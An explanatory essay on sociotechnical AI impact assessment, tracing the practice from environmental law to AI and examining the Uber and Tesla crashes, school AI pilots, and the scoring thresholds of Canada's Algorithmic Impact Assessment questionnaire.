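# Assessing AI's Effects on Society, Communities and Rights: The Sociotechnical Approach and Why It Is Hard to Institutionalise

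## What an impact assessment is and how it reached AI

The sociotechnical approach to artificial intelligence treats a technology and the people, rules and organisations around it as one system, whose effects cannot be understood by studying the technology alone. Its main practical tool is the impact assessment, a structured study of a project's likely effects on people or the environment, made to inform a decision about that project. Impact assessment began in American environmental law around 1970, spread to privacy and human rights, and reached AI in the late 2010s. Advocates of the approach now want to institutionalise it for AI, so that assessments become a standing duty with named people, a budget, a timetable and consequences, instead of depending on somebody's occasional effort.

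Suppose a welfare office is considering software that scores every benefit claim for the likelihood of fraud, so that investigators can begin with the highest scores. Before using it, the office would want to know whether high scores pick out fraudulent claims and whether the product does what the seller promises. It would also want to know whether a high score stops a claimant's payments during the investigation, whether caseworkers ever overrule the score, and whether someone wrongly flagged can find out why and complain to a person who can fix it. The seller has an obvious commercial reason to test the scores, but nobody has an equally obvious reason to study what happens to claimants. Impact assessment developed largely through attempts to make somebody do that kind of work.

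### Evaluation, audit and impact assessment

The model is the part of the software that turns a claim into a number. It is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has tuned on past cases. The system is the model plus everything needed to use it, including the data feed, the investigator's screen and the cut-off above which a claim counts as suspicious. The developer (EU law says "provider") is the organisation that builds a model or system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on or for people, here the welfare office. A single organisation can be both, as when a bank writes its own loan-screening software, and that case causes legal trouble.

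A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually apart from any particular use. For the fraud score, the developer would run the model on old claims with known outcomes and count the mistakes. An audit compares an existing system with a description or a standard. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) cites two British organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, which say an auditor asks how the system functions and whether its description is accurate. They also complained that people often confuse audits with impact assessments, although audits cover less ground and have better-developed methods.

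Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Emanuel Moss and colleagues, defines impact assessment as a process that simultaneously documents an undertaking, evaluates the impacts it might cause and assigns responsibility for them. Assigning responsibility distinguishes it from evaluation and auditing. An evaluator can report an error rate, and an auditor can report a misleading brochure, without settling who must put things right for a claimant.

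Assessors also have to look for harms that a count of errors would miss. The Data & Society team points to facial recognition, where a false match can put an innocent person in jail, but even a system that matches faces perfectly can frighten people away from a demonstration.

### From environmental law to AI

The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. Under the act, a proposed development that takes federal money or crosses state lines needs a study of its environmental effects. The list of effects was open-ended, and litigation, later statutes and scholarship expanded it over the following decades, until one study might cover river sediment, archaeological remains, traffic, human health, lost habitat, and whether the neighbours had already borne more than their share of earlier pollution.

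That looseness is much of the appeal for AI. Critics of regulation have long argued that legislators cannot write sensible rules for software they do not understand. With an impact assessment they do not have to write the science into the statute; they can require somebody to find out, write it down and answer for it. (Whether environmental studies have changed what people build is a separate and contested question.)

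Impact assessments next spread to privacy. American federal agencies must catalogue how they collect, handle and protect personal information when they launch or change a process that uses it, and must publish the result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a similar data protection impact assessment from organisations whose handling of personal data puts people's rights at high risk. Germany's public health authority had to make one in 2020 for its contact-tracing phone app, Corona-Warn, and listed businesses, hackers and government intelligence services among the possible attackers. An interest group published its own assessment, and scientists signed a critical open letter. The authority changed its approach to the app's data after the outcry, so outsiders who could write a competing assessment evidently had some leverage.

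In human rights, the corresponding text is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Consultants draw on it when a company asks them to study how its operations affect people's rights. Companies usually commission these studies voluntarily, and usually after something has gone wrong. Nike, for example, commissioned one after allegations of child labour in its supply chain.

Impact assessments reached AI through public purchasing. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed them for public bodies that buy automated decision systems, mainly in criminal justice. One argument for them, according to the Data & Society team, was that agencies often buy predictive software without knowing how it works, and would have to learn this before they could explain it publicly. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, developed the idea into a full scheme for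 public agencies. Procurement would trigger the assessment, and the public could read it and comment. The scheme was designed for purchases like the welfare office's fraud score. By 2020 New York City had an officer in charge of algorithms and a public directory of tools its agencies were already using, much less than AI Now had asked for.

In 2019, Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees federal spending, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making that requires federal agencies to assess impacts using a scored questionnaire. A bill in the US Congress that year would have extended assessment to large private companies but let each company decide whether to share the results. The EU's later AI Act requires certain deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights.

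### The ten parts of an assessment

These schemes have little in common beyond their name, so a way of comparing them is useful. The Data & Society team examined the statutes, guidance and finished reports for five established kinds of assessment (fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy) and found the same ten parts in each. Two of the team's cases illustrate these parts. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to build dozens of coalbed methane wells on federal land in Wyoming. In 2018 Facebook was under international pressure over its role in the conflict in Myanmar, where violence had driven more than half a million Rohingya into Bangladesh.

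| Part | What it settles | Gas wells in Wyoming | Facebook in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | The law or accepted norm behind the process | National Environmental Policy Act | UN Guiding Principles, with no statute |
| Actors and forum | Who must answer, and to whom | Anadarko, to the federal Bureau of Land Management | Facebook, to nobody with power over it |
| Catalysing event | What sets the assessment off | A permit application for federal land | Public pressure after the violence |
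| Time frame | When the work happens, and how often | Before the permit decision | After the events |
| Public access | Who can read the result | Everyone; the Bureau published it | Everyone, because Facebook chose to publish |
| Public consultation | Who can give evidence or object | Anyone, during a comment period | About 60 affected people and other stakeholders, in interviews that no law required |
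| Method | How assessors find things out | Fieldwork, then comparison with a smaller project and with no project | Document review, visits to Myanmar, interviews |
| Assessors | Who does the work | Consultants whom Anadarko hired | Consultants whom Facebook hired |
| Impacts | The measurable stand-ins for harm | Changes to air, soil, water, wildlife and historic remains | Effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression |
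| Harms and redress | What people suffer, and how they get a remedy | Steps to limit damage; courts can hear challenges to an inadequate study | Recommendations that Facebook could take or leave |

The company under assessment hired the consultants in both cases, so this common and reasonable concern cannot explain why the last two columns look so different. The presence or absence of an accountability forum is a more likely explanation. The Data & Society team uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of a forum as a body to which an actor must explain and justify its conduct, and which can ask questions, pass judgement and expose the actor to consequences. The Bureau of Land Management could have refused or delayed the permit, and Anadarko would then also have lost the money it had spent on the study. Facebook received its consultants' findings and decided for itself what to do about them.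 Their report never uses the word "refugee" or any common synonym, and no outside body had the authority to send it back. Under Bovens's definition, a company's voluntary promise to examine itself is not accountability, even if the company is sincere.

Timing matters almost as much. Assessors who start too early are studying an unsettled design, while those who start after the event can only draw lessons for the next one. A single assessment also becomes outdated when the project changes. For the welfare office, the useful time to assess is before it signs the contract, while it can still walk away, and again once real claimants are receiving scores.

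The choice of which impacts to measure can also decide an assessment's outcome. When Menlo Park, California, considered a large mixed-use development in 2016, its consultants converted the effects on schools, policing and jobs into a single figure, the effect on the city's budget. This made very different effects comparable, but it counted residents' losses only to the extent that they affected the budget.

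The environmental template may not carry over neatly to AI. Environmental assessors can draw on decades of research linking particular pollutants to particular illnesses, and a gas well stays in one place. Watkins and colleagues explain that algorithmic harms are harder to trace because they can be spread thinly across a scattered population, grow with the scale of the system, or arise only when several separately managed systems interact. They also concede that there is little evidence yet on whether algorithmic impact assessments will be effective, or even desirable. The ten parts are therefore best used to check whether an assessment process is complete. A process without a forum or a route to redress is clearly incomplete, but nobody has shown that a process with all ten parts protects people. In 2021 the Data & Society team judged that no existing scheme for AI had dealt adequately with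 all ten.

### The practice in 2026

In May 2025, the standards body ISO published ISO/IEC 42005:2025, international guidance on impact assessment for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI (ISO, 2025). It covers effects on individuals, groups and society, and recommends repeating the assessment from design through to monitoring after release. Guidance of this kind can set out the method and time frame for an assessment, but it cannot supply a forum.

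South Korea's AI Basic Act includes a mild duty to assess impacts. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The duty covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems behind public bodies' decisions on who qualifies for a service, according to the translation published as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The fraud score would probably fall into this category. A business that offers such a system "shall endeavor" to assess its effects on fundamental rights in advance, in the wording of Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025). BKL's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) summarises the draft official guideline, under which the business should identify the people and rights at stake,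 the social and economic effects and the patterns of use, apply evaluation metrics, and plan for prevention, compensation and improvement.

A business that skips all this faces no direct fine. Chambers lists failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative and disobeying a corrective order as the three grounds for one. The maximum is 30 million won, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) converts to about $21,000, and the ministry is deferring most fines for at least a year. Public purchasing is a more promising way to encourage assessments. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that public bodies must give priority to products that have undergone an assessment, so a seller hoping for the welfare office's business has a commercial reason to have one done.

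It remains unclear exactly who must make the effort. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, found in July that high-impact AI was still not clearly defined. In November, 김 (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* a warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won that a bank that writes its own loan-screening software could argue that it provides loans, not AI. On that reading, the bank would be neither a developer nor a deployer under the act, and would not even have to tell applicants that a machine had scored them. Kang did not accept that reading and asked the government to rule it out.

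## The sociotechnical argument: why testing a model does not show its effects

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. After the Second World War, British social scientists who had worked for the military set up the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations. One of their earliest clients wanted to know why new mining machinery was so disappointing. Tavistock researchers Trist and Bamforth published the founding study of the sociotechnical approach in 1951.

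Miners had traditionally worked in small, stable teams, each digging its own small tunnel. The mine paid each team by the weight of its coal, so the men knew at once how well they were doing and could compete with their neighbours, as Chen and Metcalf explain in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. The new machines shaved coal off one enormous face (the "longwall" method) and needed many men working at once. Managers now measured the output of the whole crowd, and men who had run their own small operation lost that role and the credit for their work. Each worker should have produced far more coal, but discontent and slowdowns wiped out the gain. Safety had also depended on the small groups, according to Psych Safety's *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, a summary of the 1951 paper.

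An engineer could have tested the machinery thoroughly without predicting any of this. Trist and Bamforth proposed designing the machinery and the working groups together, instead of installing the machines and leaving the men to adapt. Mines evidently had some choice about how to organise their men, since Tavistock researchers later described "composite" teams in the Durham coalfield. Every man in these teams had several skills, took over whatever task the previous shift had left, and drew an equal share of a common pay note.

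A sociotechnical account explains outcomes by how a technology and its surroundings interact. Chen and Metcalf distinguish this from the truism that technology affects society, which a researcher can accept while still studying the machine first and leaving its consequences for a final chapter. A researcher taking the sociotechnical view might find that a machine performed disappointingly because of how workers were paid.

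Management theorists, software designers and historians of technology took up the idea. Wiebe Bijker used it to explain why some early bicycles survived and others did not, which had much to do with people's views on how women should ride. The idea has since reached AI policy. In 2023 the US standards agency NIST described AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature" in its guidance on managing risk. European Parliament committees proposed that AI standards should cover "sociotechnical aspects", but the proposal failed in the negotiations over the EU AI Act.

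### The argument in four premises

Advocates seldom set out their whole case in one place. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. An AI system's effects arise from the system together with the setting that uses it.
2. Seeing those effects takes technical, social and legal knowledge together, plus the knowledge of the people affected.
3. Advanced systems reach users soon after developers build them, so effects begin before outside institutions respond.
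4. A timely assessment can change what a developer builds or releases.

The conclusion is that technical, social and legal experts should assess systems jointly, with affected people, and as a standing duty.

The sociotechnical argument starts from the claim that AI's effects depend partly on the setting in which a model is used. This claim comes first because the others have little point without it: if effects came from the model alone, a good model evaluation would be enough. Assessments that never changed a decision would be expensive record-keeping, however perceptive they were. The argument also assumes that a permanent duty to assess would prevent enough harm to justify its cost, a premise its advocates tend to leave out. Later sections test the claims about expertise, speed and influence on decisions.

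That claim can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that the setting contributes enough to a system's effects that nobody can work them out from tests of the model. The bolder reading is that the real causes lie in the setting and the technology is secondary. The modest reading is enough for the argument, but some of its advocates end up making the bolder claim.

### Five traps

The best-known defence of the modest reading is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Selbst, boyd and colleagues. They examine a branch of computer science that tries to make software fair by defining fairness mathematically and training models to satisfy the definition. They argue that fairness is a property of a whole court or hiring process, and that a tool used within the process cannot be fair on its own. They name five mistakes, or "traps", that result from forgetting this.

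The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that produces the result. Suppose a court uses software to recommend which defendants to hold before trial. The software recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in both group A and group B, so its recommendations show no disparity between the groups. If the judge releases ten of the 20 flagged defendants in group A but only two of the 20 in group B, the court detains 10% of group A and 18% of group B. The developer can still truthfully advertise equal treatment. Checking the training data would not reveal the problem either, because the data does not include the judge's responses to the recommendations. These numbers are invented, but Selbst and colleagues cite research showing that judges do not follow such recommendations consistently.

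Programmers learn to value code that they can reuse anywhere, and this leads to the portability trap, the assumption that a tool built for one setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues illustrate the trap with an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich. French engineers developed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

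The formalism trap is to mistake a formula for the social idea behind it. American regulators use an 80% rule of thumb to spot hiring tests that may discriminate. They look for a group whose success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Computer scientists turned the rule into a measure of bias. In law, however, a result below the threshold is only the first step in a dispute, so a model that satisfies the formula has addressed only that step. The employer can reply that the test is job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicant can then point to an equally effective, less discriminatory test that the employer refused to use.

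New technology can also change the behaviour of the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, the sociologist Steve Barley found that radiologists and technicians drew the machines into an existing power struggle over who could run them and interpret the results. The hospitals could not have predicted this by testing the scanners' image quality.

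Finally, the solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology. In an example from Chen and Metcalf, the US Congress in 2016 required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. Vendors promised less wasted time, and many federal policymakers hoped for less fraud. But much of an aide's work cannot be logged as separate tasks, and aides found the app burdensome and felt treated as suspects. A more accurate location tracker would not have helped. Chen and Metcalf think policymakers should have asked whether a surveillance app was an appropriate response to a badly strained care system.

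Selbst and colleagues based these warnings on case studies, legal doctrine and sociological theory, and did not measure how often deployed systems fall into each trap. They also admit that nobody can model an entire society, and that trying to would lose the simplification that makes computing useful. At a minimum, they want an evaluation to include one social element, such as the judge, as well as the technical one, and to be clear about which parts it covered. For the welfare office's fraud score, that might mean checking what caseworkers decided in a sample of high-scoring cases, which is manageable.

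### Three layers of evaluation

By 2023, developers were releasing generative AI, which produces text or images on request, for so many purposes that nobody could list in advance every setting where it would be used. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a team at Google DeepMind proposed dividing evaluation into three layers. To evaluate capability in the case of misinformation, testers ask how readily the model produces false statements. To evaluate human interaction, researchers study who uses the system, for what purpose, and whether they believe what they read. To evaluate systemic impact, they look for effects that appear only at scale, such as a change in public trust in the media.

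Results at one layer can give early warning of effects at the next. For example, if a system works noticeably worse for some groups of users, those groups may later fare worse in society at large. But the results do not measure those later effects. A model that often produces falsehoods may do little damage if people check what it tells them.

Other researchers adopted the scheme readily. Oduro and Kneese commended it in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a Data & Society brief aimed at the US government, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) applied it to how developers should treat disagreement among the people who label their data. Official testing has changed less. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes how the American and British government AI testing institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet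 3.5 before release. They relied mainly on standard industry benchmarks for weapons-related knowledge, hacking and software engineering, all of which belong to the capability layer.

Federal agencies' own use of AI is an exception, because a setting is easier to study when an agency has already chosen it. The Biden administration issued guidance telling agencies to assess each use of AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and the Trump administration reissued it in 2025.

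### Two fatal crashes

Car crashes are a stricter test of the claim about settings because official investigators reconstruct them second by second. Data & Society's advocates cite two crashes, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard once braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator to take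 over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during tests. It had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed how operators behaved, although it could. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for overseeing the testing poorly, and noted that the pedestrian was impaired by drugs and crossing away from a crosswalk.

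The earlier crash happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system at 74 mph ran under a lorry turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The trade magazine EHS Today reported that he had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage for so long. Good Morning America reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Tesla had let the driver use the system "outside of the environment for which it was designed".

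In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) use the two crashes to show what the technical vocabulary of AI safety leaves out. Researchers call a system "safely interruptible" if a person can always stop it. The Tesla met this definition because its driver could have braked at any moment, but he had stopped watching the road. Uber had a way to supervise its operators but hardly used it. In both cases the safeguard existed, but whether it protected anybody depended on what people did with it, which strongly supports the modest reading.

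Oduro and Kneese go further and say that both vehicles had appropriate technical safety measures, and that the crashes happened because human operators rarely used them or hesitated. The NTSB's findings do not support this. Both vehicles had technical faults, or at least design faults. Uber's software could not recognise a pedestrian crossing mid-block, its designers had ruled out emergency braking when it might still have reduced the impact, and its engineers had disabled the manufacturer's safety systems. The Tesla judged whether its driver was paying attention by monitoring his hands on the wheel, a method the NTSB considered ineffective.

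Changing any one of several parts of the system might have changed the outcome of the Tempe crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Volvo's own safety systems avoided it in 17 of the 20 simulations the company ran, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. Software that recognised the pedestrian in time might well have saved her too. A good model evaluation could have revealed an important flaw in how the software handled people outside crosswalks, but not how dangerous the flaw was, because that depended on the disabled brakes, the missing second operator and the unwatched footage. The NTSB similarly found that the risk from the software's known limitations depended on the backup measures around it.

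The car industry's history is also awkward for the bolder reading. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recalls that manufacturers once promoted the slogan "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement", which helped them steer attention away from vehicles and avoid responsibility for their design. The opposing side, which included the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader, helped draw attention to the "second collision", when the occupants hit the inside of the car, and which a seatbelt greatly softens. Looking beyond the car can turn into blaming the driver, so a sociotechnical assessor still has to examine the AI system itself.

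### When the setting decides whether a system works at all

The setting matters even when there is no accident and software does roughly what its developers hoped. Duke University Hospital uses a machine-learning program called SepsisWatch to help staff spot sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had concentrated on the diagnostic authority of doctors, but researchers whose work Chen and Metcalf summarise found that nurses and technicians did most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its output. The program disrupted routines and professional relationships, and staff had to invent new ways of communicating to make it useful. A test of the software's accuracy would not have shown that its success depended partly on the nurses.

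More recent evidence comes from two projects that worked technically and then stalled in a large public school system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) gives an insider account of both, though it does not name the school system. All three authors work at the Philippine education department's centre for AI research.

One project estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer those who may need help. The team visited a school, collected data and had an early model within two months. Extending data collection to other schools took over six more months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site and work around the school calendar. The system has since reached about a dozen schools. Before the system can expand further, the department needs more representative data and a legal basis for sharing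 health-related information about pupils. It also needs qualified people to whom schools can refer the children the system flags, because a correct result does not help a child who cannot be referred.

The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find early signs of learning difficulties. The team switched to it because the data for their original idea did not exist. Before the pilot could expand, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, safeguards against stigmatising labels, consent procedures, and a plan for continuing the project when the leadership changed. Most of these conditions have no counterpart in a model evaluation.

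Legara and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist of five things an institution needs before it deploys a system: workable approvals and routines, adequate data, people able to oversee the results, funding beyond the pilot, and legal clarity. They acknowledge that two cases from one school system do not validate the checklist, and they want independent teams to try it elsewhere. Their division between technical and institutional obstacles is a little too neat. The photograph project was delayed partly because its training data covered too narrow a range of children, and a thorough model evaluation on a representative sample could also have exposed that weakness.

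The cases still support the modest reading, because the two systems mostly failed to deliver a benefit, and accuracy figures would not have revealed why. This makes them unusual, since most writing on the subject is about harm. The cases do not show what would have happened to the children if the department had gone ahead anyway.

### When capability matters most

Supporters of model testing have a serious reply about the worst hazards, such as a major cyberattack or "weapons uplift", the extra help a model gives somebody trying to make a biological weapon. These harms require both a capable model and a person in a position to misuse it. If the model cannot do the task, it will not be dangerous in that way in any setting, and the evaluator can stop. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

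Studying the setting looks much less promising here. Attackers could be anywhere and are unlikely to agree to be interviewed. Average effects are also less useful to know when one successful attack might be catastrophic. Developers can build protections into a model before release, while protections at the point of use have to work in many places. On this view, a government with limited time and staff should spend them on capability tests and leave the study of chatbots to sociologists.

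The inability argument correctly clears a model that cannot do the task, and the sociotechnical side should concede this. Once a model can do the task, the argument no longer applies, and the evaluator has to ask who can get access, what else an attacker would need, whether the safeguards hold up in use and how well prepared the potential victims are. These questions are all about the setting. As models improve, the inability argument will apply to fewer and fewer tasks.

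Uplift is also a comparison between what a person can do with the model and what the same person could do without it, using textbooks, search engines or a rival product. Testers can estimate part of this difference by questioning the model alone, but they need human participants to measure it, so uplift belongs in the human interaction layer. Even the American and British testers who relied on benchmarks for o1 looked slightly beyond the model, since they set out to judge its potential impact in light of similar models already available.

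The Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further, arguing that risk managers should begin with the harm and work back to its causes. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. By the same reasoning, the damage from a cyberattack on a hospital depends partly on whether the hospital has kept its software up to date and can restore its records. Supporters of capability tests can fairly answer that a flood-prone city still needs a levee. The essay acknowledges that some changes to models and training data reduce harm, including those that limit a model's ability to produce images of child sexual abuse.

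The remaining disagreement is mostly about the order of work. For weapons and cyberattacks, it makes sense to test capability first and to study the setting more carefully as the model improves. For the welfare office's fraud score, a capability test adds little, because everyone already assumes that the software can rank claims, and the open question is what happens to the claimants. The two camps have found some common ground. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, was written partly by researchers concerned with the extreme risks of advanced AI. Its proposals range from interpreting the inner workings of models to studying AI accidents in their social context.

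### Whether the word still guides anyone

Another complaint is that "sociotechnical" has come to mean almost anything. In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) are reviewing how researchers use the word, starting from 1,525 articles found in October 2024. In their early results, they distinguish three uses. Some writers use the word to make a technical product look responsible or compliant, often by adding a checklist at the end. Others try to change how developers build and deploy systems, for instance by involving users in the design. A third group uses it to criticise the economic and political power behind the technology. The reviewers, who favour the approach, describe the vocabulary as "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Chen and Metcalf, who also favour it, suspect that some technologists use the word to label social problems as other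 people's responsibility.

A more damaging version of the complaint is that if the system includes everything around the technology, an assessor can never finish. No finding could then prove a sociotechnical explanation wrong, because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by pointing to "context".

The better examples avoid this because they name a particular part of the setting and imply what would change if that part were different. The claim that Uber's disabled braking system made its test car more dangerous is specific enough for Volvo to simulate. An engineer can do nothing with the claim that autonomous vehicles are embedded in society, which is true of every vehicle. At the welfare office, an assessor might claim that caseworkers almost never overrule a high score, so most of the software's false alarms end in a stopped payment. An official could check the case files, and if caseworkers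 had overruled half of the high scores, the assessor would be wrong.

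## How a questionnaire yields an impact level: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), before they use software to make or support decisions about people. Answers about the system and its setting earn points, and these points place the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The level determines which safeguards the department must put in place. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several such forms, found that only the Canadian one scored answers in real time.

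Officials can read a long report on a system's possible harms and still disagree about what to do next. The Canadian scheme settles the question with a score. A person must make the final decision if a department's system scores 54%, but not if it scores 46%, so the way the score is calculated matters a great deal.

### How answers become points

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to manage the risk.

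| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points | What the department reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Why it wants to automate, whom the programme serves, whether it needs new legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who built it, who answers for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, how it uses protected characteristics |
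| Decision | 1 | 8 | What kind of decision the system makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and ecosystems, how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, security classification, steps against bias |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom it consulted, at what stage, and what concerns they raised |
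| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, fair procedure, privacy |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | |

Most answers are choices from a list. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which examines the published form for a visa triage system, finds that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long explanation. A reader therefore learns little from the form about the people affected or the conditions in which staff use the system.

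The data questions carry slightly more points than the impact questions, and the form adds them together. A system that scored the maximum on both the decision and impact questions would get 60 points from those two parts, which is 36% of 169 and only enough for Level II. It would need about 27 more points from the other parts to reach Level III. Even the maximum for both impact and data comes to 107 points, or 63%, well short of Level IV. In practice, software that can seriously harm people will often also handle personal information and serve vulnerable groups, so it will score points in other parts. But adding the points makes a severe effect on a claimant interchangeable with an awkward data source, so a department can reach the same level with very different combinations of the two.

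### The 80% threshold

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points. This is the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they reach 80% of the maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Divide the result by 169 and read off the level: 0–25% is Level I, 26–50% Level II, 51–75% Level III and 76–100% Level IV.

Suppose the welfare office with the fraud-scoring software belongs to a federal department, and its risk answers add up to 92 points. That is 54% of 169, or Level III. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the office needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction. With 62, the score falls to 78.2, or 46%, and the software drops to Level II, while with 61 it stays at Level III.

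This office's risk score therefore falls by 13.8 points when it earns its 62nd mitigation point. Improving from 20 mitigation points to 61, or from 62 to 77, would not change the score. The deduction lowers the impact level only when the raw score is slightly above a boundary: roughly 44 to 49 points for a drop from Level II to Level I, 87 to 99 for a drop from III to II, and 129 to 149 for a drop from IV to III.

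There is a reasonable case for rewarding mitigation, because it gives officials a reason to plan safeguards while the design can still change. The 62-point threshold also favours broad preparation, since a department cannot reach it by doing one thing well. But consultation accounts for only ten of the 77 points, so a department could still qualify without consulting anyone if it did nearly everything else on the list. Points for audit trails, data checks and privacy measures can also move a system below the line at which a person must make the final decision, even though a claimant might reasonably want both an audit trail and a human decision.

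If the deduction grew in proportion to the mitigation score, up to the same 15%, there would be no jump at 62, and each extra point would take about 0.18 off a raw score of 92. Departments would then have a small reason to keep improving their mitigation and much less reason to seek the one point that takes them to 62. Seeking that point is easy now because officials can see the score as they fill in the form, although nobody has shown that they adjust their answers to get a lower impact level.

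A department cannot lower its impact level by carrying out the safeguards that level requires. To lower it, the department has to complete a new assessment with updated information about the project.

### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but incautious for risk questions, because an unknown risk counts as the smallest risk on the list.

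Suppose the welfare office bought its software from a vendor that will not explain how the model uses protected characteristics or what steps it took against bias. If full answers would have given a raw score of 92, and the missing ones account for eight of those points, the office enters 84, which is 49.7%, or Level II, before any deduction for mitigation. Because knowing less about the software can lower the score, the instruction weakens the incentive to find out how purchased software works. Creating that incentive was one of the original reasons for these assessments.

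Much of a design is still undecided when a department first completes the form, so choosing the highest option for every open question could push ordinary projects to the upper levels. The guidance also tells departments to answer every question so that the score can be accurate, and to be ready to supply documents on request. These are good reasons for leniency at the start of a project, but they are much weaker just before launch, when a department that still cannot describe its own software probably should not get the benefit of the doubt.

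Outside reviewers can catch some of the errors. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), their first task is to check the answers against the available evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that require a new form, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But departments need a peer review only for systems at Level II or above, so a system that was rated Level I because its owners knew too little about it would miss the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

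### What each level requires

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches these duties to the levels:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every channel the service uses | The same, plus a public description of the system | As Level III |
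| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Explanation to each client who is refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
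| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

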